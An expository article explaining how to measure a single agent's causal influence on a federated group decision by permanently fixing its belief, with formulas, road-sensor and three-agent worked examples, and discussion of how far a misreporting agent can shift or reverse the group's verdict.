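# Measuring an agent's causal influence on a group decision by fixing its belief

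## How a group forms a shared belief, and what intervening on one member means

When several people, sensors or computer programs pool their judgements into one decision, some usually affect the result more than others. A member's causal influence is the difference their judgement makes to the group's conclusion. One way to measure it is to fix the member's belief at a chosen value, let the others behave as usual, and record how far the group's belief moves. This method combines social learning, the study of how agents reach a common conclusion by exchanging opinions, with causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations. Much of the exact theory comes from researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

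In 2016 Volvo introduced a service in Sweden and Norway that collects road-surface information from cars through a cloud network and warns drivers approaching a slippery stretch. The company later extended it across Europe and made it standard on model year 2020 cars, according to Volvo Cars' *Volvo models across Europe to warn each other of slippery roads*. Suppose that connected cars like these have to reach a joint verdict on the condition of one road. The road is dry, but one car reports ice in every round, whatever its own sensors register and whatever the other cars report. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Influence in Federated Edge Inference*, explain influence by asking how much the group's verdict would change as a result. The larger the change, the more influential the car. Measuring it requires an exact account of how the group forms its belief and of what it means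 to fix one car's report regardless of its sensors and the other cars.

### One round of federated inference

The group chooses among a finite set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. For the road, these might be dry, wet and icy. A belief is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, for instance 0.7 on dry, 0.2 on wet and 0.1 on icy. The members are called agents, and the server that combines their beliefs is called the fusion centre. In every round, each agent makes a new observation, such as a camera frame or a wheel-slip reading, but shares only its belief.

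A round has two steps. In the first, each agent takes the group's latest belief as its starting point and updates it by Bayes' rule. That is, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of its new observation (how probable that observation would be if the hypothesis were true) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let μ(θ) stand for the group's belief in hypothesis θ, ξₖ for the observation of agent k, and Lₖ for that agent's likelihood model. The agent's updated belief ψₖ is then

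ψₖ(θ) ∝ Lₖ(ξₖ | θ) · μ(θ)

where the sign ∝ stands for the rescaling. In the second step the fusion centre takes a weighted geometric average of the n beliefs it receives:

μ′(θ) ∝ ψ₁(θ)^π₁ · ψ₂(θ)^π₂ · … · ψₙ(θ)^πₙ

The exponents are the confidence weights. They are positive, stay constant over time and sum to one. The fusion centre sends the new group belief μ′ back to every agent, and the next round begins from that belief.

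For example, three cars start with even odds between a dry road and an icy one. Car A's reading is four times as likely on a dry road as on an icy one, so its belief in dry rises to 0.8. Car B's reading is equally likely on both, so its belief stays at 0.5. Car C's reading is twice as likely on ice, so its belief in dry falls to 0.33. With confidence weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the geometric average puts the group's belief in dry at 0.63. All three cars start the next round with that belief, including car C, which had favored ice.

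Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, compared geometric averaging with ordinary weighted averaging, which is simpler. One reason to use a geometric average is that it commutes with Bayes' rule, meaning that if all agents receive the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update before or after their beliefs are combined. It also drives down belief in false hypotheses faster, except when all agents observe exactly the same data, in which case the rates are equal. However, because geometric averaging multiplies beliefs together, an agent that assigns a hypothesis probability zero forces the group's belief in it to zero as well. Ordinary averaging gives no single agent that power, so it can be more robust against a hostile member.

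The fusion centre does not need the agents' data or likelihood models, so the method suits cars that meet by chance on the same road. Federated inference differs from the better-known federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on labelled examples without handing over their data. In federated inference, each agent already has a trained model, perhaps a neural network, and the group pools these models' predictions about new, unlabelled observations. Influence here therefore means an agent's effect on the group's verdict, not how much its data shaped a model.

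### The same round as a running sum

The multiplications and rescalings turn into addition once beliefs are expressed as log-belief ratios. Let θ° be the true hypothesis and θ a false one. The group's log-belief ratio is

λ(θ) = log [ μ(θ°) / μ(θ) ]

It is positive when the group favours the truth over θ, zero when it is undecided between them, and negative when it favours the falsehood. Rescaling divides the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same number, so it drops out. Bayes' rule adds to λ the agent's log-likelihood ratio, xₖ(θ) = log [ Lₖ(ξₖ | θ°) / Lₖ(ξₖ | θ) ], which measures how strongly the new observation supports the truth against θ. The geometric average then becomes an ordinary weighted average of the quantities λ + xₖ. Since the weights sum to one, λ passes through unchanged, and the whole round reduces to

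λ′(θ) = λ(θ) + π₁x₁(θ) + π₂x₂(θ) + … + πₙxₙ(θ)

The group's position after any number of rounds is its initial position plus all the weighted evidence since then. In the three-car example, the sum is 0.5 × log 4 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × log 2, or about 0.52, which corresponds to a belief of 0.63.

In this formula, the fusion centre averages the evidence of a round rather than adding it up, so ten cars with identical readings move the group exactly as far as one of them would alone. If the ten readings were independent, a full Bayesian calculation would add up the evidence from all ten, but averaging is sensible when the fusion centre cannot tell whether they are. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Fusion Strategies for Federated Decision Making* that, with equal weights and independent observations, the rule still attains the lowest possible probability of error.

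A single observation may mislead, so the long-run outcome depends on the average of xₖ when θ° is true. This average is the agent's informativeness, dₖ(θ). It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the distributions of the agent's observations under θ° and under θ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the agent's observations have the same distribution under both hypotheses.

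For example, a road sensor might give readings that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance one, centred on 0 if the road is dry and on 0.5 if it is icy. The log-likelihood ratio for a reading ξ is x = 0.125 − 0.5ξ. When the road is dry, ξ averages zero, so the informativeness d is 0.125. A single reading is poor evidence, because about 40 per cent of readings on a dry road are above 0.25 and so favour ice. Moving the icy mean to 1 quadruples d to 0.5, since d is half the squared distance between the means. Kayaalp and colleagues simulated this second case with ten agents over 5,000 rounds and repeated the run 500 times. The log-belief ratios clustered around 2,500, as expected from 5,000 steps averaging 0.5.

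### Where the group ends up when nobody intervenes

The average step per round is the weighted sum π₁d₁(θ) + … + πₙdₙ(θ). If it is positive, the log-belief ratio grows without limit and the belief in θ shrinks exponentially. A group of the weak sensors above, with d = 0.125 each, reaches a log-belief ratio of about 12.5 after a hundred rounds, so the false hypothesis then has a probability of roughly four in a million.

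All the weights are positive, so one agent with positive informativeness is enough to make the sum positive. The resulting condition, called global identifiability, is that for every false hypothesis, at least one agent can tell it from the truth. When this holds, the group's belief in the true hypothesis converges to one with probability one (a theorem in Kayaalp et al., 2024). No agent has to be able to identify the true hypothesis alone. For example, on an icy road, a car with only a thermometer can rule out wet because the temperature is far below freezing, but it cannot tell ice from a dry road. A car with only a camera can rule out dry because the road shines, but it cannot tell ice from water. Together the two cars become certain that the road is icy, although neither would alone.

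The theorem has other conditions. Initial beliefs must give every hypothesis some probability, because the veto would remove any hypothesis given zero at the start. No single observation may be decisive. The true hypothesis must stay the same, which would not hold if, for example, a road froze at dusk. Each agent's observations must be independent from one round to the next and follow the distribution that its likelihood model assigns to the truth. A model learned from data will have difficulty meeting this last requirement, since it is at best an approximation.

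### Observing a belief and setting it

Records of whose beliefs match the group's don't show which members are influential, because the update rule carries the group's belief into each member. For example, suppose a car in the group of weak sensors has a confidence weight of 0.01. After a hundred rounds, it starts from the group's log-belief ratio of about 12.5 and adds its latest evidence, which is typically smaller than one. Its belief therefore matches the group's almost perfectly, even though only a hundredth of its own evidence reaches the group in any round.

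Members of a group can also agree because of something outside it. Suppose ice forms on a road beneath two sensors a few metres apart. Both lean towards icy in the same round, before either has received anything that reflects the other's new reading. The ice is a common cause of both beliefs, and neither sensor influenced the other. Kayaalp and colleagues use nearby sensors as their example of how similar data can be mistaken for influence. In *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, which treats groups without a server, Kayaalp and Sayed (2023) likewise note that connected people may hold similar opinions because they watch the same television channels.

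Such overlap does not change the group's average speed, but it makes any particular run less predictable. When Kayaalp and colleagues repeated their ten-agent simulation with a correlation of 0.95 between the agents' observations, the average step stayed at 0.5, because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation after 5,000 rounds of about 25 for independent observations and about 69 for the correlated ones.

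To separate influence from these look-alikes, the EPFL work uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal definition of intervention. In his framework, a causal model has one equation for each variable, describing how its causes produce its value. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines an intervention, written do(x), as replacing one variable's equation with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas and the gas feeds the flame. Someone who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is probably turned down. Someone who sets the flame low by other means, with the knob still on high, learns nothing about the knob, but the meat will still come out rare. Because the intervention disconnects the variable from its usual causes, the value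 it sets affects what comes after but gives no information about those causes.

The car that always reports ice is an intervention of this kind. A constant replaces the Bayesian update for the agent under test, m: ψₘ(θ) = μₘ(θ) in every round, where μₘ is the fixed belief the investigator chose. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(ψₘ := μₘ). The intervention removes two arrows into the agent's belief, one from its own observations and one from the group belief that the fusion centre sends back. Everything else runs as before. The other cars still observe and update, and the fusion centre gives agent m the same confidence weight and includes the fixed belief in the average each round. Kayaalp and Sayed hold the belief fixed permanently because they want to measure the total long-term effect, and a single false report would have only a transient effect.

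If an observer finds the first sensor confident of ice, that is evidence of ice on the road, so the observer should expect the second sensor to report ice too. If an investigator instead sets the first sensor's belief to icy, the state of the road and the second sensor's readings do not change. The fixed belief can still influence the second sensor's belief, but only through the group average, which becomes the second sensor's starting point in the next round.

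The intervention can be hypothetical, with the investigator changing one equation and calculating the consequences without tampering with a car. This requires knowing the equations, which the investigator cannot infer from records of beliefs alone. Pearl insists that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. In an engineered system, the assumption is comparatively safe because the designers wrote the update and averaging rules. When people exchange opinions, the same rules are only a model of their behaviour, and an error in the model carries over into the measured influence.

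Without the intervention, the group's belief in the truth goes to one in the long run. Fixing agent m's belief generally makes the group's belief settle lower, and the influence score is the size of that drop.

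## The influence score and its formula

Let μ∞(θ°) be the group's long-run belief in the true hypothesis when every agent behaves as usual, and let μ̃∞(θ°) be its long-run belief in the truth when agent m's belief stays fixed in every round. The influence score of agent m is the difference between them:

Cₘ = μ∞(θ°) − μ̃∞(θ°) = 1 − μ̃∞(θ°)

The first term is 1 because a group that satisfies global identifiability becomes certain of the truth. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the group ends up certain of the truth despite the fixed belief, and a score of 1 means it ends up giving the truth no probability. Kayaalp and Sayed note that the score can also be read as controllability, meaning how easily agent m could steer the others.

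The score compares beliefs rather than log-belief ratios because the log-belief ratio grows without limit when there is no intervention. A difference between log-belief ratios would therefore be infinite for every agent.

### Why one agent, and why in every round

When only one agent's belief is fixed, the whole drop is due to that agent. The other agents still react, and the measurement includes their reactions because they pass on the effect of the fixed report. Kayaalp and Sayed also extend their formulas to several agents fixed at once, but this gives only the set's joint influence, not how much each member contributed.

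A temporary intervention would give every agent a score of zero. Suppose the group of weak road sensors has reached a log-belief ratio of about 12.5 when a car with a confidence weight of 0.2 reports even odds once and then returns to normal. The ratio falls to about 10.1, which sets the group back about twenty rounds. The ratio then grows by 0.125 per round as before, and the group's belief in the truth still goes to one. The same would happen after a thousand false reports, as long as they eventually stopped.

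### Deriving the limit

In an ordinary round, each agent's contribution to the fusion centre's average is λ(θ) + xₖ(θ), the group's log-belief ratio plus the agent's new evidence. Under the intervention this remains true of every agent except m, whose contribution is now a constant:

r(θ) = log [ μₘ(θ°) / μₘ(θ) ]

This is the log-belief ratio of the fixed belief. The weights of the other agents add up to 1 − πₘ. The group's new log-belief ratio is therefore

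λ′(θ) = (1 − πₘ)λ(θ) + Σ(k≠m) πₖxₖ(θ) + πₘr(θ)

where the sum runs over all agents except m. In the ordinary round, λ passes through unchanged. Here a fraction πₘ of it disappears every time, because agent m no longer hands the group's belief back to the fusion centre. The group keeps gathering evidence, but it also keeps losing some of what it had.

The next step is to average over the random observations. Each xₖ has the average dₖ, the agent's informativeness, so the expected log-belief ratio λ̄ follows

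λ̄′(θ) = (1 − πₘ)λ̄(θ) + Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ(θ) + πₘr(θ)

It stops moving when the loss in a round, πₘλ̄, equals the other two terms. Setting them equal and dividing by πₘ gives the limit:

λ∞(θ) = (1/πₘ) Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ(θ) + r(θ)

The expected ratio converges to this value because its distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − πₘ each round. The limit does not depend on the starting point or the round in which the intervention begins.

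The factor 1/πₘ is the number of rounds' worth of the other agents' evidence that the group holds, however long it has been running. Evidence they supplied j rounds ago keeps only (1 − πₘ)ʲ of its original strength, and the sum 1 + (1 − πₘ) + (1 − πₘ)² + … equals 1/πₘ. The group holds five rounds' worth if the fixed agent has a weight of 0.2, and a hundred if the weight is 0.01.

Correlations between the agents' observations leave the limit unchanged, just as they leave the group's average speed unchanged when nobody intervenes.

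Kayaalp and colleagues checked the formula on twelve simulated agents deciding between two hypotheses from Gaussian readings. The odd-numbered agents had an informativeness of 0.125 and the even-numbered ones 0.5. Confidence weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.125. They fixed the belief of agent 1, whose weight was 0.125, at even odds and averaged 1,000 runs of 500 rounds each. The formula gives a limit of 2.375 here, and the simulated average closely followed the theoretical curve.

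### From the limit to a score

By definition, e^(−λ(θ)) is the ratio of the belief in θ to the belief in the truth. Adding up these ratios over all the false hypotheses, plus 1 for the truth itself, gives 1/μ(θ°), because the beliefs sum to one. With only two hypotheses, the group's belief in the truth is therefore the logistic function of its log-belief ratio, and the score is what remains:

μ̃∞(θ°) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ∞)), so Cₘ = 1 / (1 + e^(λ∞))

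For any number of hypotheses, the limit has to be calculated separately for each false one, and the score becomes

Cₘ = 1 − 1 / ( 1 + Σ(θ≠θ°) [μₘ(θ)/μₘ(θ°)] · exp{ −(1/πₘ) Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ(θ) } )

Because the score sums over hypotheses, it can be high even if the other agents fail to rule out only one alternative. In the icy road example with two cars, each with a weight of 0.5, suppose the camera car has an informativeness of 1 against dry and 0 against wet, and the thermometer car has 0 against dry and 2 against wet. If the investigator fixes the thermometer car's belief at one third for each hypothesis, the camera still lowers the belief in dry, whose log-belief ratio settles at 1. Nothing lowers the belief in wet, which stays level with icy. The group ends with about 0.42 on icy, 0.42 on wet and 0.16 on dry, so the thermometer car's score is 0.58. The camera car's score is slightly lower,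 at 0.53, because the thermometer is better at excluding wet than the camera is at excluding dry.

The long-run belief in these formulas is computed from the average log-belief ratio, so it differs slightly from the average belief. The two differ because the group's beliefs keep fluctuating under the intervention, as new evidence arrives and old evidence fades, and because the logistic function that converts log-belief ratios to beliefs is curved. Kayaalp and Sayed average the log-belief ratios because this gives closed formulas in terms of informativeness. The average belief would also depend on how much the evidence varies, and therefore on the correlations between agents.

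### A worked example with three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C are choosing between two hypotheses. Their confidence weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their informativeness is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so C has the best data but the smallest weight. Multiplying each agent's weight by its informativeness gives the evidence it adds per round, which is 0.05 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.08 for C. Without an intervention, the group's log-belief ratio rises by 0.19 per round on average.

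Fixing each agent in turn at even odds makes r zero. When A is fixed, B and C supply 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 per round, and dividing by A's weight of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.28. The same calculation gives (0.05 + 0.08)/0.3 ≈ 0.43 for B and (0.05 + 0.06)/0.2 = 0.55 for C.

| Fixed agent | Weight | Informativeness | Limit of the log-belief ratio | Group's belief in the truth | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
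| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Agent A is the most influential, although its observations are the least informative. The three agents' scores are close together and all fairly high. Any one of the agents can keep the group's confidence from rising much above 50% by reporting even odds forever.

The group can lose confidence quickly. Suppose it has run normally for a hundred rounds and reached a log-belief ratio of 19, which gives the false hypothesis a probability of about six in a billion. If A's belief is then fixed at even odds, the expected ratio falls to 9.64 after one round, 4.96 after two and 2.62 after three. After ten rounds it is 0.30, almost at its limit, which corresponds to a belief in the truth of 0.57. The decline is slower if C's belief is fixed instead, because the group loses a fifth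 of its accumulated evidence per round rather than half.

The belief continues to fluctuate around these limits. If the readings are Gaussian, like those of the road sensors, and independent between agents, the log-belief ratio with C fixed has a standard deviation of about 0.49. The group's belief in the truth then lies between roughly 0.51 and 0.74 in two thirds of the rounds. Its average is about 0.627, and the formula gives 0.634, so the choice of average makes little difference here.

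The three scores add up to 1.19, so they cannot be percentages of a total. Shapley values, by contrast, divide a group's result among its members. The scores of two agents also do not add up to their joint influence. With A and B both fixed at even odds, only C supplies evidence, and the group loses 0.8 of its log-belief ratio in each round. The ratio converges to 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which corresponds to a joint score of 0.475. The separate scores of A and B sum to 0.82, which is higher because fixing A alone already leaves the group with little confidence for B to remove.

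### What raises and lowers the score

A larger confidence weight raises an agent's score in two ways. The group loses more of its accumulated evidence each round, and the other agents have less weight to replace it with, since the weights sum to one. If the other agents keep their relative weights, the first term of the limit equals (1 − πₘ)/πₘ times their weighted average informativeness. For agent A, that average is 0.28. Cutting A's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the limit by nine, to 2.52, and lowers A's score from 0.43 to 0.07, and the score approaches zero as the weight does.

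The more informative the other agents are, the less a fixed belief sways the group. Doubling the informativeness of all three agents doubles each limit, and the scores fall to 0.36, 0.30 and 0.25. Kayaalp and Sayed point out that a single agent has the most difficulty controlling the rest when the fusion centre gives the most informative agents the largest weights. If the others can't tell the hypotheses apart, the first term of the limit vanishes and the group adopts the fixed belief. The score also rises as the fixed belief moves further from the truth.

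An agent's own informativeness does not appear in its score, because the intervention disconnects the agent from its observations. If agent A received a sensor ten times better, its score would still be 0.43. However, the scores of B and C would fall, because A would now supply more evidence whenever one of them was fixed. Better data therefore improves an agent's rank without changing its score. Writing T for the evidence that the whole group gains per round without an intervention, the limit can be rearranged as

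λ∞(θ) = T(θ)/πₘ − dₘ(θ) + r(θ)

When agents have equal weights and the same fixed belief, their scores differ only because of dₘ, so with two hypotheses the best informed agent has the highest score. If A, B and C each had a weight of one third, their scores would be 0.35, 0.38 and 0.43, the reverse of the original order. In the simulated group of twelve, agents 1 and 2 have equal weights, but the formula gives a score of about 0.09 to agent 1 and 0.12 to agent 2, whose observations are better.

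Whether the formula applies can also depend on an agent's informativeness. The definition subtracts from 1 on the assumption that the complete group can identify the truth. If the thermometer on the icy road were broken, neither car could tell ice from water, and the group would not become certain of ice even with no belief fixed. Subtracting from 1 would then count the group's existing doubt as an effect of the fixed belief.

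As a group of identical agents grows, each agent's influence falls much faster than its share of the weight. With n agents of equal weight and informativeness d, the limit under a uniform fixed belief is (n − 1)d. For two hypotheses and weak sensors with d = 0.125, the score is 0.47 in a group of two, 0.25 in a group of ten and about four in a million in a group of a hundred. The car with a weight of 0.01, whose belief matched the group's almost perfectly, also has a score of about four in a million.

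This steep decline comes partly from the scale. Beliefs of 0.99999 and 0.999 differ by less than a thousandth, but the second leaves a hundred times as much probability on false hypotheses. An engineer who needs very low error rates may therefore learn more from the limit λ∞ than from the score. With two hypotheses and the same kind of fixed belief, however, both rank the agents in the same order.

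### Where the measure comes from

Kayaalp and Sayed introduced the score in a 2023 preprint, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They defined agent m's influence on agent k in a network as the drop in k's long-run belief in the truth when m's belief is fixed. A group with a fusion centre is a special case that behaves like a network in which every agent listens to everyone and applies the same set of weights, so agent m has the same influence on each of the others. In a 2024 paper in the *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*, Kayaalp and colleagues applied the definition to federated inference and also covered agents that miss some rounds.

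The score is a special case of a more general definition of causal effects. Following Pearl, Kayaalp and Sayed compare how a system behaves with and without an intervention. They credit Eichler and Didelez (2010), in *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series*, with first applying this approach to general time series. That work contrasts interventions with Granger causality, a common econometric test of whether the past of one series helps to predict another. Prediction alone would be misleading for the two neighbouring ice sensors. If one reacted to ice slightly sooner, its past readings would help to predict the other's, even if neither affected the other.

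*Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) distinguishes an idle regime, in which a variable arises naturally, from an atomic intervention, which forces it to take a chosen value. In the paper, a causal effect can be any function of the distribution that results from the intervention. The main example is the average causal effect, the expected value of one series a given number of steps after an intervention in another. The influence score follows this pattern, with agent m's belief as the variable under intervention, the group's log-belief ratio as the outcome, and the number of steps going to infinity. The logistic function then converts the expected outcome into a belief.

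Eichler and Didelez mostly consider an intervention at a single point in time, whereas the influence score requires one in every round. They also assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and set its average without intervention to zero, so the expected value after an intervention equals the change it causes. The log-belief ratio of an undisturbed group keeps rising, so it is not stationary. The influence score instead uses certainty of the truth as its baseline.

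## Which belief to fix, and what the score then means

The influence score depends on which belief the investigator fixes. In the worked example, fixing agent A's belief at even odds gave it a score of 0.43. If A instead reports a belief of only 0.1 in the truth in every round, its score is 0.87. Fixing B's or C's belief at 0.1 gives scores of 0.85 and 0.84 respectively. Each agent therefore has a curve of scores, one for each belief at which it could be fixed. Kayaalp and Sayed call this a dose-response curve, by analogy with a drug whose effect depends on the dose.

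### The score as a curve

| Fixed belief in the truth | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An agent that is permanently certain of the truth has a score of 0. One that gives the truth no probability has a score of 1, however small its confidence weight, because geometric averaging makes the group's probability zero whenever one agent's is zero. Fixing either extreme belief would therefore give every agent the same score and not help to rank them.

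The score is above zero even when the fixed belief favours the truth. With A's belief in the truth fixed at 0.9, the group's belief in it settles at 0.92. The group's verdict, meaning the hypothesis it believes most, is still correct, but the group stays short of the certainty it would otherwise reach. The score includes this shortfall as A's influence.

The shape of the curve is easier to see on the scale of log-belief ratios. Let a(θ) stand for the part of the limit that comes from the other agents' evidence, (1/πₘ) Σ(k≠m) πₖdₖ(θ). The limit is then

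λ∞(θ) = a(θ) + r(θ)

where r is the log-belief ratio of the fixed belief. Raising r by one raises the limit by one, whether the agent's weight is 0.5 or 0.01. An agent with little weight pushes the group only slightly in each round, but the group also loses little of that push from one round to the next, so the pushes accumulate. A small weight makes the agent's effect slower and increases a, but it does not make the group's final position less sensitive to what the agent reports.

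With two hypotheses, all agents therefore have the same S-shaped curve, shifted by different amounts. The curves meet only at the two ends, so A has the highest score at every fixed belief in between.

### Why the authors chose a uniform belief

A curve is awkward for comparing many agents, so Kayaalp and Sayed summarise it by its value at a uniform fixed belief, which gives each of the H hypotheses a probability of 1/H. This value is the uniform-belief score. One advantage is that an investigator can set a uniform belief without knowing which hypothesis is true.

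The authors justify this choice by saying that it corresponds to a derivative. The causal effect of a treatment with only two settings is the difference between their outcomes, and the counterpart for a continuous dose is the rate at which the outcome changes as the dose increases slightly. Here the dose is the misinformation ratio s(θ) = μₘ(θ)/μₘ(θ°), the fixed belief in a false hypothesis divided by the fixed belief in the truth. The ratio is 1 when the two beliefs are equal and 9 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

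The derivative of the score itself would not be a good summary, because it depends on the dose. For agent A it is 0.245 at s = 1 but only 0.012 at s = 9, where the score has little room left to rise. Kayaalp and Sayed therefore use the odds of the score, C/(1 − C), which the formula for the score turns into a simple sum:

Cₘ/(1 − Cₘ) = Σ(θ≠θ°) s(θ) · e^(−a(θ))

The odds are linear in the misinformation ratios, so if all the ratios rise together, the odds rise at the constant rate Σ e^(−a(θ)). A uniform belief sets every ratio to 1, so the odds of the uniform-belief score equal this rate. For agent A the rate is 0.756. Multiplying it by 9 gives odds of 6.8, which correspond to the score of 0.87 in the table.

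With two hypotheses, this is a good argument for the summary, since an agent's uniform-belief score determines the rest of its curve. However, the derivative is of the odds, not the score. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Impact Analysis for Asynchronous Decision Making*, refer to an "equivalence" with the causal derivative effect, while Kayaalp and Sayed more cautiously call the derivative of the odds a proxy.

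With three or more hypotheses, a single number no longer determines the curve, and the ranking of agents can depend on which false hypothesis the fixed belief favours. On the icy road, the thermometer car scored 0.58 and the camera car 0.53 under a uniform fixed belief. If the fixed belief instead puts 0.6 on dry and 0.2 on each of the other two hypotheses, the camera car scores 0.76 and the thermometer car 0.68. Fixing the camera car's belief towards dry does more harm because the remaining car has no evidence against dry. With 0.6 on wet, the thermometer car scores 0.77 and the camera car 0.58. An investigator worried about one mistake should therefore fix a belief that favours it.

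### Comparing scores between problems

The uniform-belief score cannot exceed 1 − 1/H. Since a(θ) is never negative, each of the H − 1 terms in the odds is at most 1, so the odds are at most H − 1. An agent reaches this maximum only if the others can't distinguish the truth from any false hypothesis, and the group then adopts the uniform belief.

The ceiling is 0.5 for two hypotheses and 0.67 for three. Kayaalp and colleagues also applied their method to seven cameras that jointly estimate how many people are in an area. The 51 hypotheses are the whole numbers from 0 to 50, so the ceiling is 0.98.

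The meaning of a score therefore depends on the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, a uniform-belief score of 0.5 means that the other agents have no useful evidence. With 51 hypotheses, if the other agents rule out every false count equally well, the same score means that the group still considers the true count fifty times as probable as any other.

A score can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose an engineer splits the false hypothesis in the worked example into two, and each agent is as informative against either half as it was against the original. The limit with A fixed remains 0.28 against each false hypothesis, but A's uniform-belief score rises from 0.43 to 0.60, partly because a uniform belief now puts two thirds of its probability on falsehoods instead of half. The group ends with a belief of 0.40 in the truth and 0.30 in each alternative, so its verdict is still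 correct. The separate limits a(θ) are more suitable than the score for comparing problems of different sizes.

### How wrong an agent must be to reverse the verdict

An agent that always reports a uniform belief can hold the group back, but it cannot make the group's expected log-belief ratio favor a false answer, because its own ratio r is zero and the others' contribution a is never negative. At worst the result is a tie, like the one between wet and icy when the thermometer car is stuck.

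To reverse the expected verdict, the agent has to favour a false hypothesis strongly enough to outweigh the others' evidence, so that r(θ) is below −a(θ). With two hypotheses, this happens when its fixed belief in the truth is below

1 / (1 + e^a)

This is also the formula for the uniform-belief score, so the score is the point below which an agent's steady report reverses the expected verdict. Agent A must report a belief in the truth below 0.43, B below 0.39, and C below 0.37. In the simulated group of twelve, agent 1 would need to go below about 0.09. This reading is more concrete than the derivative, and it shows that a higher score means more power because the agent can reverse the verdict with a less extreme report.

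With more hypotheses, each false one has its own threshold. If the thermometer car's belief is fixed, any preference for wet over icy puts wet ahead of icy, the true state. To put dry ahead of icy, the car's belief in dry must be at least 2.7 times its belief in icy, because the camera supplies evidence against dry.

A very low threshold does not protect the group from an agent that can report any number. In a group of a hundred identical weak road sensors, each has a uniform-belief score of about four in a million. If the group runs normally for a hundred rounds and one sensor then starts reporting a belief of one in a billion in the truth, the expected log-belief ratio turns against the truth after about ninety more rounds, even though the other 99 sensors continue to supply correct evidence. Kayaalp and colleagues expect malfunctioning agents to send moderately wrong beliefs and malicious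 ones to send extreme beliefs, so a low uniform-belief score is more reassuring about a broken sensor than about a hostile one.

### Power to move the group and information supplied

An agent's score does not depend on how informative that agent is, so it measures how far the agent could move the group, not how much the group learns from it. In the worked example, agent C supplies 42% of the evidence that the group gains in a normal round, B supplies 32% and A supplies 26%, yet A has the highest score and C the lowest.

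An engineer deciding which sensor to upgrade therefore needs a different measure than an engineer deciding which sensor to guard. Power also differs from responsibility, which is harder to assign when several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome.

Normalised scores can obscure this. In their charts of the twelve simulated agents and the seven cameras, Kayaalp and colleagues divide each score by the sum of all the scores. An agent's normalised score depends on its own informativeness, but only because better data for that agent lowers the other agents' scores. If A's informativeness rises tenfold, B's score falls from 0.39 to 0.13 and C's from 0.37 to 0.06. A's share of the total then rises from 36% to 70%, although A has no more power over the group than before.

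The distinction also affects how to interpret results from real data. Kayaalp and Sayed estimated influence among twenty Twitter users who posted about cryptocurrencies. One of them, User 2, had a central position in the network, mainly because Elon Musk followed the account, but little estimated influence. They attribute this to low informativeness, reasoning that people who mostly repost their neighbours' messages add little of their own. In their formula, however, a user's influence on anyone else does not depend on that user's own informativeness. Low informativeness could lower User 2's place in the ranking by making other users more influential, but it cannot explain why User 2 has little influence on particular neighbours. The cause must be the network's weights or how well informed the other users are.

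### Lost confidence and wrong verdicts

The score uses the expected log-belief ratio, but the verdict is wrong whenever the actual, fluctuating ratio falls below zero. The chance of error therefore depends on the size of the fluctuations as well as on the average, so a score of 0.43 does not mean that the group is wrong 43% of the time.

Research on groups that deliberately forget old evidence provides the tools to calculate this chance. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, wanted agents to notice when the truth changes. In their example, ten agents forecast the weather, and after 200 rounds the data switch from sunny to rainy. With the usual update rule, the agent they plotted first switches to cloudy and settles on rainy only around round 550. If the agents discount their accumulated evidence by a fixed fraction each round, they respond almost immediately but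 never become certain.

An agent with a fixed belief causes the same kind of forgetting, and the fraction lost equals the agent's confidence weight. Bordignon and colleagues proved that under this kind of forgetting, the log-belief ratios keep changing but their probability distribution converges, so the long-run chance of a wrong verdict is well defined.

For the worked example, this chance can be calculated from the model if the readings are Gaussian with variance one. Suppose A's belief is fixed at even odds. In each round, the variance of the group's log-belief ratio shrinks by a factor of (1 − πₘ)², and the other agents' new evidence adds an amount V. The two balance when the variance is

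V / (1 − (1 − πₘ)²)

The log-likelihood ratio of a Gaussian reading has a variance of 2d. If B's and C's readings are independent, B contributes 0.3² × 0.4 = 0.036 to V and C contributes 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032. Dividing their sum by 0.75 gives a variance of 0.091, or a standard deviation of about 0.30. The ratio is normally distributed around 0.28, so it is below zero about 18% of the time.

The chance of error changes much more abruptly with the fixed belief than the score does. If A reports a belief of 0.6 in the truth instead of even odds, the verdict is wrong about 1% of the time. If A reports 0.3, it is wrong 97% of the time, but A's score rises only from 0.34 to 0.64 between these two beliefs.

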